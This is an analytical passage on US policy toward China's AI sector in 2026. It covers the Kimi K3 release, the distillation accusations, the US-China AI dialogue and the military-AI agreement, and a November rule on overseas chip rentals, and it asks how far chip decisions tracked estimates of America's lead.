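Some US actions that looked like responses to Kimi K3 had started before Moonshot released it. On July 15, 2026, the day before the release, Congress was preparing bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and the White House was launching a program to coordinate with AI companies on repairing software flaws, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

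That same day Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the American lead averaged six to nine months. He thought it could have been twice as long, "a year to 18 months", if Chinese companies hadn't distilled American models. Chhabra did not explain the larger figure, and Anthropic wanted the government to act against distillation. He said the company was shutting down millions of accounts a week for helping with distillation.

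After K3 came out, even Ryan Fedasiuk, whose report said China had caught up, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". The administration responded mainly with accusations. Michael Kratsios made them against Moonshot, over banned chips and copying from Anthropic, and Bessent called Chinese distillation "IP theft".

These accusations suggest that the administration took K3 seriously, but they concern how Moonshot built the model, not how far behind it was. The White House could have made the same accusations about a model that was a year behind, though it would probably have had less reason to, because few people would have cared where a weak model came from.

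The administration also reportedly considered barring Chinese models such as K3. Moonshot posted K3's weights on July 27, 11 days after releasing the model. After that, a ban could stop American companies from using K3 openly but could not recall copies already downloaded. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter arguing that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Anthropic did not sign, though Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning such models.

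McGuire thought the letter was partly irrelevant, because nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general. Officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which are open. He also argued that the danger would grow as these models improved, since users can remove the safeguards. A ban on that basis would depend on what the models can do, because a Chinese model good enough to hack companies by itself would be dangerous even if American models were two years ahead.

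Lutnick cited the joint American and British evaluation of K3's hacking ability as proof of American leadership. McGuire read the same evaluation as showing that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, and used it to argue that China was keeping up and that the US should cut off China's computing power. The evaluation covered only hacking, so it was weak evidence for either claim about AI as a whole.

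### The autumn summits and the AI dialogue

In September 2026 US authorities repeated the distillation accusation, this time against Chinese companies in general. Later that month Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI. The timing suggests that the administration was willing to confront China and talk to it at the same time.

The first session took place before the leaders met. China's Commerce Ministry said it was held during a round of trade negotiations in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the governments made the dialogue official and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the timing of the next session. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese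 government "in November 2026".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that analysts saw some value in the new working groups, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

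On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes further than the 2024 one between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

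It is hard to tell how much further the agreement goes. Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the launch of a large attack. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

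The two governments have held at least one round of the dialogue, in September. It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. The Shenzhen meeting produced a principle about military AI, but AsiaOne's account of the results doesn't mention a separate session on testing or incidents. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit how fast either country develops AI.

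### The November rule on rented chips

On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule's two main parts.

The first requires a license for a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the government's measure of chip performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Chinese companies may have been renting far more, the equivalent of hundreds of thousands or even millions of H100s. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

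The second part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach banned buyers. American companies are exempt if they report every month. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced and said in May 2025 it would drop.

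If the government enforces this rule, it could be the largest change in chip policy of the period, because most such rentals had been legal. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The announcement calls the US the global leader in the technology but gives no estimate of its lead.

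The rule had several more immediate causes. A week earlier, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent then said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department issued the new rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen another department write one of the bureau's rules.

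Congress was also pressing for action. The House had already passed a bill to extend the controls to rented chips, and senators wanted the power to review licenses for chip sales to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The president's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) linked the rule's timing to predictions of intense congressional oversight and worries about smuggling. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

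The administration still let China buy the H200, which Bessent said remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could get with a license. He added that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". So far, that makes the 2025 decision to allow H200 sales look less important for the lead than its supporters or critics expected.

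### How closely decisions followed the lag

The table sets the main chip decisions beside estimates of the American lead from about the same time:

| Date | Decision | Estimate of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stop H20 sales | Three to six months (Sacks, January) |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Three to six months (Sacks, June) |
| December 2025 | Allow H200 sales | Seven months on average since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
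| May 2026 | About ten Chinese companies reported cleared to buy the H200 | About eight months (CAISI) |
| November 2026 | Restrict chip rentals abroad | About six months (Sullivan, October) |

US chip policy matched changes in the estimates of China's lag only faintly. The government allowed H200 sales when the estimates were somewhat longer and restricted rentals when they were somewhat shorter, as officials might if they feared that China was catching up. But the estimates differed by only a month or two, which is less than the usual disagreement between evaluators. The clearest policy reversal, over the H20, came with no change in the estimate.

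The strongest case that a new Chinese model changed US chip policy is that the November rule followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand, and in November the government began requiring licenses for chips going there. The four-month gap is consistent with a link, since rules take months to write. But the accusation gave officials a reason to care about where Moonshot got its chips, not about how many months K3 trailed US models. Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia raised a similar concern without any new model, and the House bill on rentals dates from the year before K3.

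It is easier to find officials who used estimates to support positions they already held than officials who changed their positions because of them. Sacks argued against regulation before and after he raised his estimate of the lead. Lutnick presented one evaluation after another as proof that America was winning. Both men may have believed their figures, but changes in the estimates don't seem to have affected what either wanted to do.

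The main public explanations for the most important chip decisions contained no figure for the lead. Officials talked about magnets, jobs, taxpayers and loopholes. When they did quote an estimate, they were more often arguing about regulation or diplomacy. These statements do not establish that officials picked their figures to fit decisions they had already made.

New models did affect what the government paid attention to. Without R1, the leaders of the House China committee would probably not have asked about the H20 when they did, and CAISI might not have received orders to measure Chinese models. K3's release led to public charges against Moonshot and a debate about banning its model. In both cases the alarm came more from the sudden release than from careful measurement, and it spread before CAISI had published an evaluation.

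The public record doesn't rule out that private estimates mattered more. Officials may have seen intelligence about Chinese developers, or seen American models that no outsider could test, and they didn't have to publish an estimate. But Trump's account of the delay over Megaspeed doesn't depend on such an estimate. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it".
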